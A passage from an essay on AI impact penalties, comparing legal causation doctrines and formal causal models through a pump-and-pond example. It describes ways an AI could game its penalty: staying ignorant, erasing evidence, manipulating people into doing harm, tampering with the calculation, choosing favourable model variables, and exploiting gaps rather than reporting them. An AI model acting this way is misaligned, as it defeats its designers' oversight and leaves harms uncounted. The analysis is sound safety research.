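Yudkowsky has a more serious objection to counting only predictable effects. He worries that doing so confuses what the AI knows with what happens. Under such a rule, an AI might be allowed to release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would be hurt.

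Suppose an AI releases a solvent into the water supply of a city with a million people, and it expects three extra deaths. Each resident's risk of dying rises by only three in a million. The city normally has about 10,000 deaths a year, and the total varies by about 100 from year to year, so three more deaths hardly change the probability of any particular total. If the designers add up the differences in probability across all possible totals and halve the result, they get only about 0.012, so the AI receives almost no penalty for the three deaths it expects to cause.

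A penalty on the expected number of deaths would be 3, however uncertain the AI was about the victims. So the objection is strong against R and much weaker against a penalty on expected harm. But to penalize expected harm, the designers would have to say how much a death counts compared with, for example, a change in air pressure, which R does not require. A court would have no difficulty either, because it can treat poisoning as a foreseeable kind of harm without knowing who will drink the water.

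Ignorance is harder to deal with. Negligence law holds people responsible for harms they should have foreseen, even if they didn't, but an AI's penalty covers only what the AI predicts. Armstrong and Levinstein note that when the AI predicts something badly, its two probabilities tend to move closer together. They regard this as an advantage because it helps separate accidental effects from deliberate ones, but it also gives the AI a reason not to find out what its solvent does.

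Armstrong suggested a way around this in an earlier post, *Reduced impact AI*. The AI imagines a much smarter version of itself that examines a snapshot of the world fifty years later, with the slightly blurred position and velocity of every particle. It then estimates the expected value of

P(S | X, B) / P(S | ¬X, B)

S is the snapshot and B is what people knew before anyone tried to start the AI. A ratio near 1 means even the smarter version couldn't tell whether the AI had ever existed, and a large ratio brings a large penalty. The AI can't lower this penalty just by knowing little, provided it can reasonably estimate what a better predictor would notice.

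The AI does have a reason to remove evidence. One commenter imagined an AI that ran amok for 49 years and spent a final year putting everything back. Someone replied that this would be almost impossible to hide, because light leaving Earth would already have carried a record of those years into space. The commenter agreed that hiding it would be very difficult but still saw a perverse incentive. A smaller harm, such as polluting a river for a week, would be much easier to clean up.

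### When somebody else makes the last decision

Many of an AI's effects depend on how people respond to it. In law, a later person's free and culpable act can break the causal chain between an earlier person's act and the harm.

Suppose a man puts a bomb beside a prison wall so that some inmates can escape. He knows the explosion will kill a guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A passing stranger relights it because he enjoys explosions. Under the usual rule, the first man did not legally cause the guard's death, although the guard would have lived if the man had not placed the bomb.

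The stranger breaks the chain because he acted voluntarily, for reasons of his own, and was highly culpable. Someone who is merely careless does not break it, nor does a young child, a person acting under threat, or someone whose motive came from the first wrongdoer. The legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known defence of this approach, arguing that in both law and ordinary speech, people treat free, informed human actions and coincidences as the points where a causal chain starts or stops.

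Judges don't always explain their decisions so clearly. *Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) discusses a shop owner who remained liable although four other people had intervened over many months. The court said that the "active force" of his wrongdoing had not yet "come to rest". Knobe and Shapiro call this test inscrutable and doubt that the court could have used it to reach its decision.

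The AI researcher Alex Turner ran into the same problem when trying to define an AI's side effects. Suppose an AI moves a vase aside, and a person then decides to break it. Penalizing the AI for the broken vase gives it a reason to control what people do around it, which is a form of interference. But if the penalty never covers what people choose to do, the AI can get them to do its damage for it.

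Turner first found a way to leave people's own effects out of the penalty. At each step, the AI compares what follows if it carries on with what follows if it stops, much as with a stepwise baseline. It then counts only the effects that end up happening, so an AI that pushes a vase off a table and catches it is not penalized. This solves the policing problem but leaves the AI free to manipulate people. Turner came to doubt that any concise rule could avoid hard value judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

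One reply is that a penalty for people's reactions might just make an AI careful not to influence them, because controlling everybody would itself be an enormous effect. That may be true of extreme control, but locking one gate to keep one farmer out has a very small effect compared with the water it saves.

The legal rule falls between Turner's two options. Suppose the pump system earns its usual 10 if the pond ends up empty, even if someone else empties it. Suppose also that nobody would have emptied it in the system's absence.

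| How the system gets someone else to drain the pond | Does that person break the chain? | Penalty |
|---|---|---:|
| It threatens the sluice keeper | No, the keeper acts under threat | 100 |
| It tells the keeper that the landowner ordered it | No, the keeper does nothing culpable | 100 |
| It pays a contractor to do it illegally | No, the system supplied the motive | 100 |
| It publishes a survey, and a water thief happens to use it | Yes | 0 |
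| It publishes the survey so that a thief will use it | No, the system intended the harm | 100 |

The last row follows the old maxim that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. It is the hardest row to apply, because someone has to find out why the system published the survey. Designers might recalculate the plan's score without the thief. If publishing the survey is then no longer worthwhile, the system was probably relying on him.

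The rule gives the system no reason to police the thief, since it isn't responsible for what he freely decides to do. But most people who react to an AI are doing ordinary things, such as buying a product it recommended or leaving a gate open because they trust it to keep watch. Their decisions don't break the chain of causation, so the AI still has a reason to influence or prevent them. Designers also have to define culpable conduct before they can use the rule, which brings back the value judgments that Turner hoped to avoid.

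### The missing life buoy

The but-for test also requires someone to establish what would have happened otherwise, and often nobody can. *New York Cent. R. v. Grimstad* (Ward, 1920) describes the death of a barge captain in Brooklyn. After a tug bumped the barge, the captain's wife came out and found him in the water about ten feet away, holding up his hands. He couldn't swim. She ran to the cabin for a line, but he had disappeared by the time she came back.

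The jury found the railroad that owned the barge negligent for not equipping it with life-preservers. Ward overturned the verdict because nothing showed that a life buoy would have saved the captain. His wife would have had to reach it in time and throw it close enough, and he would have had to catch it and stay afloat. Ward called the jury's conclusion "pure conjecture and speculation".

A chain like this can easily fail even if each step is likely to succeed. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of success, independent of the others, all four would succeed about 41% of the time. On those figures, the captain would probably have drowned anyway, so the missing buoy would not count as a cause of his death.

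Other judges have been more generous. Clark (1940), in *Kirincich v. Standard Dredging Co*, considered a deckhand who fell into the water near Fort Lauderdale before dawn. The crew threw him thin lines, and one landed within two feet of him, but he never took hold of it. Clark thought the man might have saved himself with something larger that floated, and quoted another judge's view that courts should not insist on certainty where certainty is impossible. Clark also acknowledged that the result depended on the outlook of the judges.

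One response is to treat the lost chance as the harm. The court then asks whether the victim's chance of avoiding the injury would have been better without the act, rather than whether the injury would have happened without it. The missing buoy took away perhaps a 41% chance of survival, which is a loss even if the captain would probably have died anyway.

The court came close to this approach in *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers, Inc.* (Sobeloff, 1962). Robert Gardner, a seaman, disappeared from a ship off Florida between 6 p.m. and 11:30 p.m. The captain searched the ship and had the Coast Guard notified, but he never turned back, although doing so would have delayed the voyage by half a day at most. Sobeloff held that the captain's failure to turn back was a cause of the death if it destroyed a reasonable possibility of rescue. He added that it had destroyed any evidence of whether a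 search would have worked, though he didn't rest the decision on that.

Courts can also make the defendant disprove causation. The Second Circuit, which also decided *Grimstad*, did this in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999). A seventeen-year-old had caught his hand in a meat grinder that had no safety guard and no warning about using it without one. The manufacturer argued that he had not shown that a warning would have prevented the injury. The court said he didn't have to, because the lack of a warning was negligent for the very reason that it tended to cause this kind of injury. The manufacturer had to produce evidence that this case was an exception.

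The judges cited *Zuchowicz v. United States*, which *Self-Proving Causation* (Abraham, 2013) treats as the most provocative case of its kind. A patient had received an excessive dose of a drug. The court held that proof of the negligent overdose was legally sufficient evidence of causation, because overdoses often increase the risk of harm.

Lost chance is the better model for an impact penalty. Suppose an AI manages 100 barges and saves money by leaving off the buoys. If one person falls from each barge, and a buoy would have given each of them a 41% chance of survival, about 41 people die who would have lived. A penalty for lost chances counts those 41 deaths, but a rule that counts only deaths a buoy would probably have prevented counts none, because each person's chance was below 50%.

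### An AI that judges its own case

In *Gardner*, the widow's expert testified that a search of the ship's route would probably have succeeded. The shipowner's experts thought there was hope only if Gardner had fallen in shortly before 11:30. The trial judge ruled for the owner, but the appeals court reversed. One appeals judge dissented because the ship had covered 85 miles in the hours in question, the night was moonless, and nobody knew where to look. No one can be certain who was right, but people who wanted a different result criticized each estimate.

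An AI that calculates its own penalty has no such critics, and it gains from a low estimate. Armstrong and Levinstein describe two ways it could tamper with the calculation. If the penalty's definition refers to what a piece of equipment calculates, the AI could alter the equipment. It might also leave the equipment alone and change how it processes the data beforehand.

An AI can have a similar problem without lying or tampering with anything. Suppose a pump system looks at 1,000 ponds, each of which has a 50% chance of drying up without it, so the expected penalty for draining any of them should be 50. The system's estimates of that penalty are right on average, but their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. It drains a pond whenever its estimate is below the reward of 10, which will happen at about 23 ponds because of errors in its favour. The system estimates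 that it will lose less than 10 units of water at each of these ponds, but it loses 50 on average.

Designers could borrow the rule from *Liriano* and assume that a pond would have stayed full unless someone other than the system shows otherwise. A good reason to put the burden on the system is that once it has drained the pond, nobody can observe whether the pond would have stayed full, just as nobody could tell whether a search would have found Gardner.

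A second forecaster would help. If it makes independent errors of the same size, and the designers use the higher of the two penalties, the system will wrongly drain about one pond in 2,000 instead of 23 in 1,000. But two AI models that learned from the same data may make many of the same mistakes, in which case the second would provide much less protection. Rewarding the second model for finding a higher penalty wouldn't be enough, because it could claim that every pond would have stayed full. Someone would still have to judge between the two forecasts.

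## Replacing but-for with tests of contribution

Two forecasters can disagree about the penalty for draining a pond because it depends on what would have happened if the system had left the pond alone. Somebody who finds a pump running beside an empty pond would normally ask the simpler question of whether that pump emptied it. Lawyers and computer scientists have tried to turn this question into an exact test of contribution. A penalty based on such a test would not fall to zero just because another pump was ready to empty the pond.

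### A necessary part of something sufficient

The best-known legal test of contribution is Richard Wright's NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, a condition contributed to a result exactly when some set of actual conditions was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without that condition. Wright and Puppe trace the idea to the nineteenth-century philosophers Arthur Schopenhauer and John Stuart Mill, who noticed that an effect almost never follows from one thing alone.

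Suppose first that Ann's and Ben's fires merge and destroy the farmhouse. Ann's fire, dry fuel, oxygen, no rain and a standing house are together sufficient to destroy it. Without her fire, the other conditions in that set are not sufficient, so her fire contributed. The set can omit Ben's fire because a sufficient set doesn't have to include everything that was present. By the same reasoning, Ben's fire contributed too.

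If Ann's fire arrives at two o'clock and Ben's at half past, the list for Ben's fire is missing an item because no house is standing when it arrives. Only Ann's fire contributed, so the test agrees with the courts in both cases. The test also counts the pump system with an idle backup as a contributor. The system's pump and a full pond were enough to produce an empty pond, and the backup played no part because it never ran.

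The test also works when no single cause is necessary or sufficient. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case, twenty-six mill owners each let sewage into a creek, and the stench made a downstream owner's land useless. No single mill let in enough to matter. If it took the sewage of any fifteen mills to ruin the land, each mill's sewage was a necessary part of some set of fifteen, so all twenty-six contributed. Likewise, if it takes any three of the five machines to open the sluice gate, each machine is a necessary member of some set of three, and a penalty for the whole loss would be 100 for each machine instead of 0.

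The NESS test is harder to apply when a small contribution accompanies a large one. Dyrkolbotn imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a whole one. He thinks the test does not count Jane as a cause, because any sufficient set that includes her half dose must also include Julie's dose, which is enough without her. But when a small fire joins a big one, Wright describes the big fire as "at least" big enough to burn the house with the small one's help, which is true but leaves out the big fire's full size. Described the same way, Julie gave Bob at least half a dose and Jane's half made up the rest, so the same test counts Jane as a cause, contrary to Dyrkolbotn's reading.

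Wright's reading is safer for a penalty, since otherwise a system could escape the penalty for running a half-sized pump because a full-sized one was also running. But it also counts a pump that takes a cupful of water as a contributor to the loss of the whole pond. The test gives only a yes or a no, so designers would still have to choose an amount.

Wright accepts that jurors could not apply the test in full. Jane Stapleton instead proposes removing the other causes one at a time until the result depends on the one we are studying. This works for two hunters who shoot someone at the same moment, but Wright shows that it fails for preemption. Suppose Bob poisons Mary's tea, and Dave shoots her dead before she drinks it. If we remove the shot, the poison kills her, and if we then remove the poison, she lives. Stapleton's method therefore counts the poison as a cause of Mary's death, even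 though she never drank it.

Armstrong and Levinstein's patch, in which each AI calculates as though the others were off, makes the same mistake. It would give a penalty of 100 to a second pump that starts up beside an already dry pond, though this error is at least on the safe side.

### The second bridge

Fumerton and Kress doubt that the NESS test handles preemption better. In their example of the late ship, Wright excludes the second collapsed bridge because the ship never got that far. But the second collapse blocked the only channel, and the ship was below it. Those facts and the laws of nature guarantee that the ship will be late, even if it never gets near the second bridge. So the second collapse is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Someone could make the same argument about Ben's fire, which was already on its way and guaranteed there would be no farmhouse by evening.

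Wright's test runs into difficulty because one fact can guarantee another without causing it. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun together guarantee the pole's height, but the shadow does not cause that height. Wright could answer that the set must be *causally* sufficient. Fumerton and Kress reply that the test would then use causation to explain causation.

Wright thanked his critics in an article published the same year. He wrote that he had always meant that causal laws run from cause to effect, and that everything specified in such a law must have existed on the occasion in question. A collapsed bridge stops a ship when the ship reaches it, so the second bridge did not stop this ship, which never got that far.

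This gives the right answers only to someone who already knows which laws are causal and what steps they involve, so it is probably circular as a definition of causation. The circularity matters less to engineers, who do not have to define causation from nothing. They know that a pump empties a pond by moving water through a pipe, and they can check whether any water went through the backup's pipe.

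Their objection about chance is more of a problem for AI. In the example of the bomb with a radioactive trigger, nothing guaranteed that the bomb would explode in the owner's lifetime, so planting it was not part of any sufficient set. If there were only one bomb, planting it would still count as a cause under the but-for test, but the neighbour's bomb makes that test fail too. The effects of an AI's actions are rarely guaranteed, so a penalty needs a way to handle chance.

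### Freezing what actually happened

Computer scientists mostly approach the problem with causal models. A causal model is a list of variables with equations that show how each one depends on others. Some values, such as the weather, come from outside the model. Each equation runs in one direction. If the water left in a pond equals 100 minus the water pumped, changing the pumping changes the water left, but pouring in more water does not change the pumping. This avoids the flagpole problem, but only because whoever wrote the equations specified the causal direction.

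The outside values can include chance events. In the bomb example, one outside value is the moment when the trigger decays. Once we fix that moment, everything else in the model is determined, and planting the bomb can count as a cause. An AI that is looking ahead can assign a probability to each set of outside values. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) call the result a probabilistic causal model in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*.

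Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of "actual cause" for such models in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. In this modified version, X is a cause of a result if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the result both happened.
2. For some set of other variables, if we freeze them at the values they actually had and then change X, the result does not happen.
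3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

In symbols, the second condition is

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

Here φ is the result, ¬φ means it doesn't happen, and x′ is some other value of X. W is the set of frozen variables, and w stands for their actual values. If W is empty, this is the but-for test, so every but-for cause still counts.

Earlier versions of the definition let the other variables take values they never had. Halpern's modified definition only allows them to be held at their actual values, on the grounds that what matters is what actually happened. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) still uses the modified definition, with preemption and overdetermination as its two main test patterns. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) also describes a cause as "contingent on" a context that keeps its actual values.

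The pond with an idle backup needs three variables:

S = 1 if the system drains the pond, and 0 if not

B = 1 − S (the backup runs only if the system doesn't)

E = max(S, B) (the pond ends up empty if either one runs)

In the actual world, the system drains the pond (S = 1), the backup does not run (B = 0) and the pond ends up empty (E = 1). If we change S to 0, B becomes 1 and the pond still ends up empty, so the system counts as harmless under the but-for test. If we instead hold B at its actual value of 0 and change S to 0, the pond stays full (E = 0). The system is therefore a cause of the empty pond, and its penalty measured against this world is 100. Draining the pond would give it a score of −90, so it leaves the pond alone.

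The backup's reliability no longer affects the penalty. With a backup that worked 95% of the time, the ordinary penalty was 5. Here the penalty is 100, because even a perfect backup does not run when the system does. For the same reason, two systems that back each other up no longer reduce each other's penalties.

We need a more detailed model if the backup starts half an hour after the system, whatever the system does, and the pond is already empty by then. S and B are then both 1 and play the same role in the equation for E, so the model is the same as for two pumps working side by side. Halpern adds a variable for whether the backup removed any water, which it does only if the system has not already emptied the pond. If we freeze that variable at 0, the system is again the only cause.

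### Part of a cause

Suppose pumps P and Q start together, and either could empty the pond by itself. If we switch off only P, Q still empties the pond. Holding Q in its actual state makes no difference, because Q is already running. So neither pump is a cause by itself. If we switch off both, the pond stays full, so the pair is a cause and each pump is part of it.

Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under his definition. An impact penalty would have to apply to parts of causes too, or neither pump would be penalized. But that can also penalize systems that contributed nothing to the outcome. Suppose a system shuts the gate on an irrigation ditch that a drought has already dried up, and the field below dries out. Either a shut gate or a dry ditch is enough to keep water off the field, so the gate and the drought are together a cause, just like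 P and Q, even though the gate held back no water. If a variable is added for the water the gate held back, the gate is no longer part of the cause and the system is not penalized.

A more detailed model can also make each pump a full cause. Suppose the model records that P and Q each removed 50 units. If we freeze Q's amount at 50 and switch off P, 50 units remain in the pond. P is now a cause of the pond being empty, with a measured loss of 50, and would score −40, which is enough to keep it off.

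The NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl approach usually agree. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test matches the earlier Halpern–Pearl definition, and all the examples he and Pearl had discussed meet those conditions.

### Removing everyone together

Some lawyers prefer to keep the but-for test and apply it to a group. The American torts treatise *Prosser and Keeton* proposed that when several people's combined conduct is a but-for cause of a harm, but testing them one at a time would clear them all, each of them counts as a cause. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to follow this rule in *Burrage*, the heroin case.

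The rule works for the pumps. If we switch off P and Q together, the pond keeps its 100 units, so each pump gets a penalty of 100. The rule also works for the five machines at the gate, whether opening the gate takes one, three or all five of them.

But if someone adds a sixth machine that stood beside the gate and never pushed, the group of six is still a but-for cause. Halpern's third condition excludes the idle machine by requiring that a cause have no unnecessary members. When any three of the five can open the gate, stopping any three leaves too few to open it, so any three of the five form a cause.

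Someone still has to decide which machines to include in the model. Suppose a valley's ponds run dry after 5,000 households each take a few buckets and two companies run pumps. A model of only the two companies might show that each is a small part of the problem, while a model of everyone makes each household part of the cause. The rule doesn't determine which group should be used to set a penalty, and charging each household for all the lost water would be absurd.

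### Dividing the loss

Charging every member of a group for the whole loss also makes the penalties add up to far more than the harm. One alternative is the Shapley value. We imagine switching the pumps on one at a time and note how much each one adds to the total water removed. Each pump's share is the average of the amounts it adds over all possible orders.

Whichever of P and Q comes first removes all 100 units, and the other removes nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each share is 50. With n such pumps, each comes first in 1/n of the orders, so each share is 100/n, and the shares always add up to 100. Courts divide liability in a roughly similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can consider the strength of each person's causal connection as one factor, along with fault.

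Another option is a degree of responsibility, devised by Hana Chockler and Halpern. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) use it to assess AI agents after something has gone wrong. They count the variables in the smallest cause that includes an agent's action, add the number they had to freeze, and divide 1 by the total. P and Q each get 1/2. Du and Chen warn that these are grades, not shares, so they need not add up to 1.

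The table compares the penalties for five machines that all push the gate open, for a loss of 100.

| Machines it takes to open the gate | But-for test | Whole loss for each contributor | Degree of responsibility × 100 | Shapley share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 33 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |

Every figure in the last three columns exceeds the reward of 10, so the machines leave the gate shut. Under the but-for test, they leave it shut only when all five have to push to open it.

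### More than ten pumps

Shapley shares shrink as the group grows. With ten pumps, each pump's share is a penalty of 10, which cancels its reward of 10. With twenty, the penalty falls to 5 but the reward is still 10, so all twenty run and drain the pond.

This may not be a mistake. If twenty farmers each get irrigation worth 10, the total benefit is 200 and the pond was worth only 100, so the water was worth using by the designers' own figures. If instead the company gives all twenty pumps the full reward for the same job, the mistake is in the rewards. Splitting one reward among the pumps works here because Shapley shares always add up to the whole loss, although it did not stop the four powerful pumps under the but-for test.

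It is a failure if the penalty is meant to be a limit. Armstrong and Levinstein capped the task score so that no task could justify an enormous impact, but Shapley division undoes this for large groups. A thousand systems that can each earn 10 would together accept any loss below 10,000. Designers could penalize every contributor for the whole loss once it passed some fixed size, and divide only smaller losses. They would have to choose that size, but they already have to choose μ.

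Idle machines create a worse problem. Suppose one system drains the pond while ten capable backups stand by. The ordinary Shapley calculation includes all eleven, because it counts what each could have removed if its turn had come first. The system's share is about 9.1, so it drains the pond for a small profit, and a company could arrange this just by buying spare pumps. The degree of responsibility also falls to 1/11, because we have to freeze all ten backups to show that the system made a difference.

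Designers can avoid this by first finding which machines removed any water and then dividing the loss among only those, because a machine that never ran should not lower another's share. In this example, the system would get the whole penalty of 100.

The calculation can also become large. A general Shapley calculation for 20 different agents involves more than a million possible groups, and someone has to work out what each group would have done.

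### Blame among AI agents

Du and Chen's system starts with a similar check. It keeps a signed record of every message between agents and discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, then grades the rest. It then reruns the incident with each suspected cause changed to see whether the harm goes away.

Audita was tested on teams of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. Each method's error was the distance between the responsibility it gave each agent and the correct figure. The error was 0.589 for a language model that read the transcript and named a culprit, 0.223 for a Shapley method, and 0.159 for the version of Audita that could not see the correct answers.

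These results are weaker evidence for the causal test than they seem. The correct figures came from the same Chockler–Halpern calculation that Audita uses, combined with rules about each agent's duties, so Audita had an advantage. When Du and Chen removed the duty rules from Audita, its error rose to 0.408, higher than the Shapley method's. Much of Audita's improvement therefore came from those rules.

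The experiments give better evidence against looking for a single culprit. In 95% to 98% of the failures, depending on the set of problems, the cause involved both a solver and the aggregator that should have caught its mistake. A separate set of simulated robot accidents included 300 with no culprit. Audita identified no culprit in any of the 300, while the language-model judges identified one every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

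Du and Chen also show how one agent can make another a cause of harm. A dishonest agent can follow the rule "if the victim's message arrives, send the harmful command; otherwise behave". The victim's message is then a true but-for cause of the harm. Similarly, a rival could set its pump to empty the pond only on days when our system records the water level. The system would then incur a contribution penalty of 100 for recording the level.

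Du and Chen report involvement separately from blame, and blame an agent only if its own recorded conduct broke a duty. The system that records the water level is therefore not blamed merely for being involved. But the verdict then depends heavily on how the duties are defined. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of blame flipped in 69.8% of cases.

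### A pond that was about to dry up

Freezing what actually happened also removes an excuse that many people would accept. Suppose the system drains the pond today, but a drought would have dried it out next month anyway. The drought never dries the pond, because the pond is already empty. If we freeze that fact and switch the system off, the pond stays full, so the penalty is 100. With an absence baseline, the penalty would be close to 0.

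This is the right answer to who emptied the pond, but using it to guide the system's actions would be wasteful. In the earlier example of 100 ponds that seemed about to dry up, a contribution penalty would save the 20 that were going to survive, but the water in the other 80 would evaporate unused. Designers might reasonably accept that waste if they don't trust the system's forecasts.

Wright would settle contribution first and then consider the drought under the no-worse-off limit. A designer could instead do both in one step with the more general definition of actual cause in *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), which lets the user choose what may be held fixed. The designer could hold fixed what other machines did but not the weather. The idle backup would then no longer lower the penalty, but the drought still would.

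### Who writes the equations

The choice of variables can change the verdict even when every prediction stays the same. Suppose P and Q run together again, and the model has an extra variable A, which is 1 if P runs and Q doesn't, and 0 otherwise. The pond is empty if Q runs or A is 1. These equations are correct for every combination of pumps. With both pumps running, A is 0. If we hold A at 0 and switch off Q, the pond stays full, so Q is a cause by itself and P is not part of any cause. Swapping P and Q in the equations reverses this result.

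Halpern gives a similar example involving a forest fire. He thinks it is good that the result depends on the choice of variables, because the variables people choose reflect what they care about. That seems fair for someone investigating a fire, but it is much more worrying if P writes the model that determines its own penalty.

Whether an act counts as a cause can also depend on what options someone else had. Dyrkolbotn points out that, under Halpern's definition, Jane's half dose is part of the cause of Bob's death if Julie could only have given a half dose or a whole one, but not if Julie could also have given nothing. It is hard to see why the causal status of Jane's dose should depend on whether Julie had that third option.

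Freezing can also make an event count as a cause when most people would say it isn't one. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right, and the tracks meet again further on. If the model records which track the train used, we can freeze "the train did not use the left track" and undo the switch. The train then never arrives, so the engineer counts as a cause of its arrival. Halpern's remedy is to ignore imagined worlds that are less normal than the real one, which excludes this world because the train vanishes at the switch.

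Designers should be careful about borrowing that remedy. Penalizing the system with an idle backup requires imagining that the system is off and the backup fails to start. Pumps do fail, so this scenario is less strange than a vanishing train. But it becomes stranger as the backup becomes more reliable, and a strict rule about normality would exclude it, so the system would again avoid the penalty.

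Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of actual cause is the right one. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) likewise says examples may be the only general way to defend such a definition, although it gives a formal justification for a restricted class of cases. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), some authors have stopped looking for a single definition and argue for several.

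Relying on examples is risky when an AI will search for exceptions. Under the 2001 definition, a man who loaded a gun that nobody fired could count as a cause of a death from a different gun. The definition changed after Pearl and a colleague, Hopkins, published that example. A pump system that found a similar gap in its penalty would gain more by draining the pond than by reporting the gap.

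## Measuring harm against a chosen default

A test of contribution can establish that the pump system emptied the pond, but not whether that left anyone worse off. The neighbours may have relied on the water, or wanted the pond gone because of the mosquitoes.

An absence baseline uses one subtraction to decide both whether the AI contributed to a harm and whether it left the victim worse off. Wright keeps these questions separate by first settling who contributed and then applying the no-worse-off limit.

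Two rival definitions of harm from 2022 also separate them. Both compare what happened with a default. The designer chooses that default, and it need not be the AI's absence.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without treatment.

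The penalty R doesn't distinguish the treatments. Each raises the chance of survival from 50% to 80%, a gap of 0.3. To tell them apart, we have to compare the two worlds patient by patient, which Richens and colleagues do with this formula:

h = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here a is the action the AI took, y is the outcome, and y* is an outcome that might have followed if the AI had taken the default action instead. P is the probability of y* given what actually happened. U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The sum runs over every possible y*, and the max means that only losses count.

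If the default is no treatment, the expected harm is the share of patients who die under treatment but would have lived without it. For Treatment 1, that share is 0. Treatment 2 kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it, and half of them would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. The AI then maximises U − λh, where λ sets how much extra weight harm receives.

These figures depend on knowing how the treatments work. A trial would show only that 50% of untreated patients survive and 80% of treated ones do. Those results fit both a treatment that harms nobody and one that harms 20% of patients. An AI that estimates its own harm could therefore accept all the trial data and still choose a flattering figure.

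### A lower dose and a safer trade

Richens and colleagues also applied their formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model that predicts from trial data how much each dose reduces symptoms. The default was a dose of zero. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ set to 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Accepting a 2% smaller average improvement reduced expected harm by 90%, and accepting a 0.2% smaller one reduced it by half.

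This was a calculation, and nobody gave patients the lower doses to test it. It also assumes a particular link between how the same patient would do on different doses, which no trial can observe directly. But it suggests that an AI can sometimes avoid most of the harm with only a small loss of benefit.

Avoiding risk doesn't have the same effect. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20. A risk-averse assistant may shrink the investment or cancel it, but however cautious it is, it never makes the trade, because its score penalises it for the market's swings as if it had caused them.

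When the default is leaving the investment alone, an assistant that counts harm makes the trade once λ is above about 12. It isn't penalised for losses Alice would have suffered anyway. A designer who dropped the but-for comparison altogether would lose this benefit.

### Alice, Eve and the golf clubs

The same comparison causes trouble when somebody else would have done the harm anyway. Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. If the default is that Alice leaves Bob alone, Eve takes the clubs in the imagined world, so the formula gives Alice's robbery a harm of 0.

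Richens and colleagues handle this by measuring harm along particular causal paths. They ignore the effect of Alice's robbery on Eve, so Eve stays inactive in the imagined world, as she was in the real one. Bob then keeps his clubs in that world, which means Alice has directly harmed him.

Someone still has to choose which causal paths to count. In one story, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots Bob to spare him the pain. Both stories have the same causal model, and in both Alice's act produces the middle of three outcomes for Bob. Richens and colleagues want to treat the theft as harmful but not the shooting, so they use the direct path for the theft and the total effect for the shooting.

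They think the right question depends on the case, since "did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous. That seems reasonable for people discussing Alice, but an AI running a pump with a backup would have a reason to choose the total effect every time.

### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues put the default on the outcome instead of the action. Under their definition, an event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

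1. The person ends up below a default level of well-being, d.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" here has the Halpern–Pearl sense, which allows us to hold other facts fixed as they actually were. In their example of preemption, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. He would have died even without the heart attack, so it counts as harmless under the but-for comparison. But the cannonball didn't kill him, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. If the default is being alive, the heart attack therefore harmed him.

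Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn this into an amount:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

u(o) is the person's actual well-being, and u(o′) is what it would have been under the alternative. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the largest harm counts. The formula uses the lower of d and u(o′) because the default may be out of reach. If surgery can only relieve a disease for a while, a patient who gets that relief is still below the default of good health, but the surgery hasn't harmed them if nothing else would have done better.

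This approach finds that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%, whereas Richens and colleagues found 0% and 10%. Under Treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and four-fifths of them (16% of all patients) would have survived on Treatment 2. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients. The disease would have killed half of them anyway, but that presumably doesn't excuse the harm, just as the cannonball doesn't in the Batman example.

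Richens and colleagues think the 16% is a mistake. People usually call a drug that saves fewer patients than its rival less effective, not harmful. An expanded version of *Quantifying Harm*, released after Halpern's death in February 2026, keeps the figure. It objects that Richens and colleagues use but-for causation, compare each treatment only with no treatment, and take the untreated outcome as the default.

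### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction much worse than the illness. According to Beckers and colleagues, prescribing that drug is the obvious default action, so the rival definition compares the prescription with itself and finds no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison, and that giving no treatment would be the natural one here. Beckers and colleagues then ask what makes a default legitimate, since a default has little purpose if any action will do.

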